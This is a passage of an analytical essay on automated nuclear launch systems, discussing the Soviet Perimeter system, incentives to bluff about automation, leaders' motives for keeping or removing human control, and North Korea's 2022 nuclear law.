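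This finding gives a government more reason to claim that it has an automatic system than to build one. The respondents took the system's existence as given, but a real opponent would have to be convinced. Schwartz and Horowitz note that states would be tempted to bluff, because a successful bluff brings the same advantage without the danger. Medvedev's mention of the Dead Hand in his quarrel with Trump required no new equipment. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so its purpose at the time cannot have been coercion.

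Those who expect humans to stay in the launch decision rely on leaders' self-interest. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that nuclear launch is the last thing a national leader would hand to a machine, and calls the agreement between Biden and Xi "low-hanging fruit". That criticism of the agreement also supports the prediction, because leaders can easily keep a promise to do what they already want to do. The best historical example is the Soviet General Staff's rejection of the automatic trigger, which came when fear of a decapitation strike was at or near its height and without a treaty or any public pressure.

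But a ruler who wants control may prefer a machine if he distrusts his officers, because a machine cannot refuse an order or join a coup. Schwartz and Horowitz think this may make claims of automation more believable when they come from such governments. Blair similarly attributed some of Perimeter's automation to leaders who disliked delegating. The wish to keep control could therefore protect the leader's own decision while removing everyone below him who might have stopped a mistake. Perimeter's command missiles removed the silo crews in roughly this way.

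The pressure to automate a launch decision depends largely on how long a country's forces can wait. A state with submarines at sea or hidden mobile missiles can allow five minutes for human thought after an attack with almost no loss, so competition gives it little reason to cut that time. The same five minutes would use up nearly all the time available to a state that must fire within six minutes or lose its arsenal. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore recommend forces that can survive a first strike as the surest protection against automated threats. They also suggest a treaty against automatic launch, even though nobody could verify it.

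By this reasoning, the most likely candidate for an automatic trigger is a small nuclear power that fears for its leader's life. North Korea fits that description, and it is not among the seven states that have promised human control. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces orders a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatically" may refer to standing orders for officers rather than a machine, but the law is unclear.
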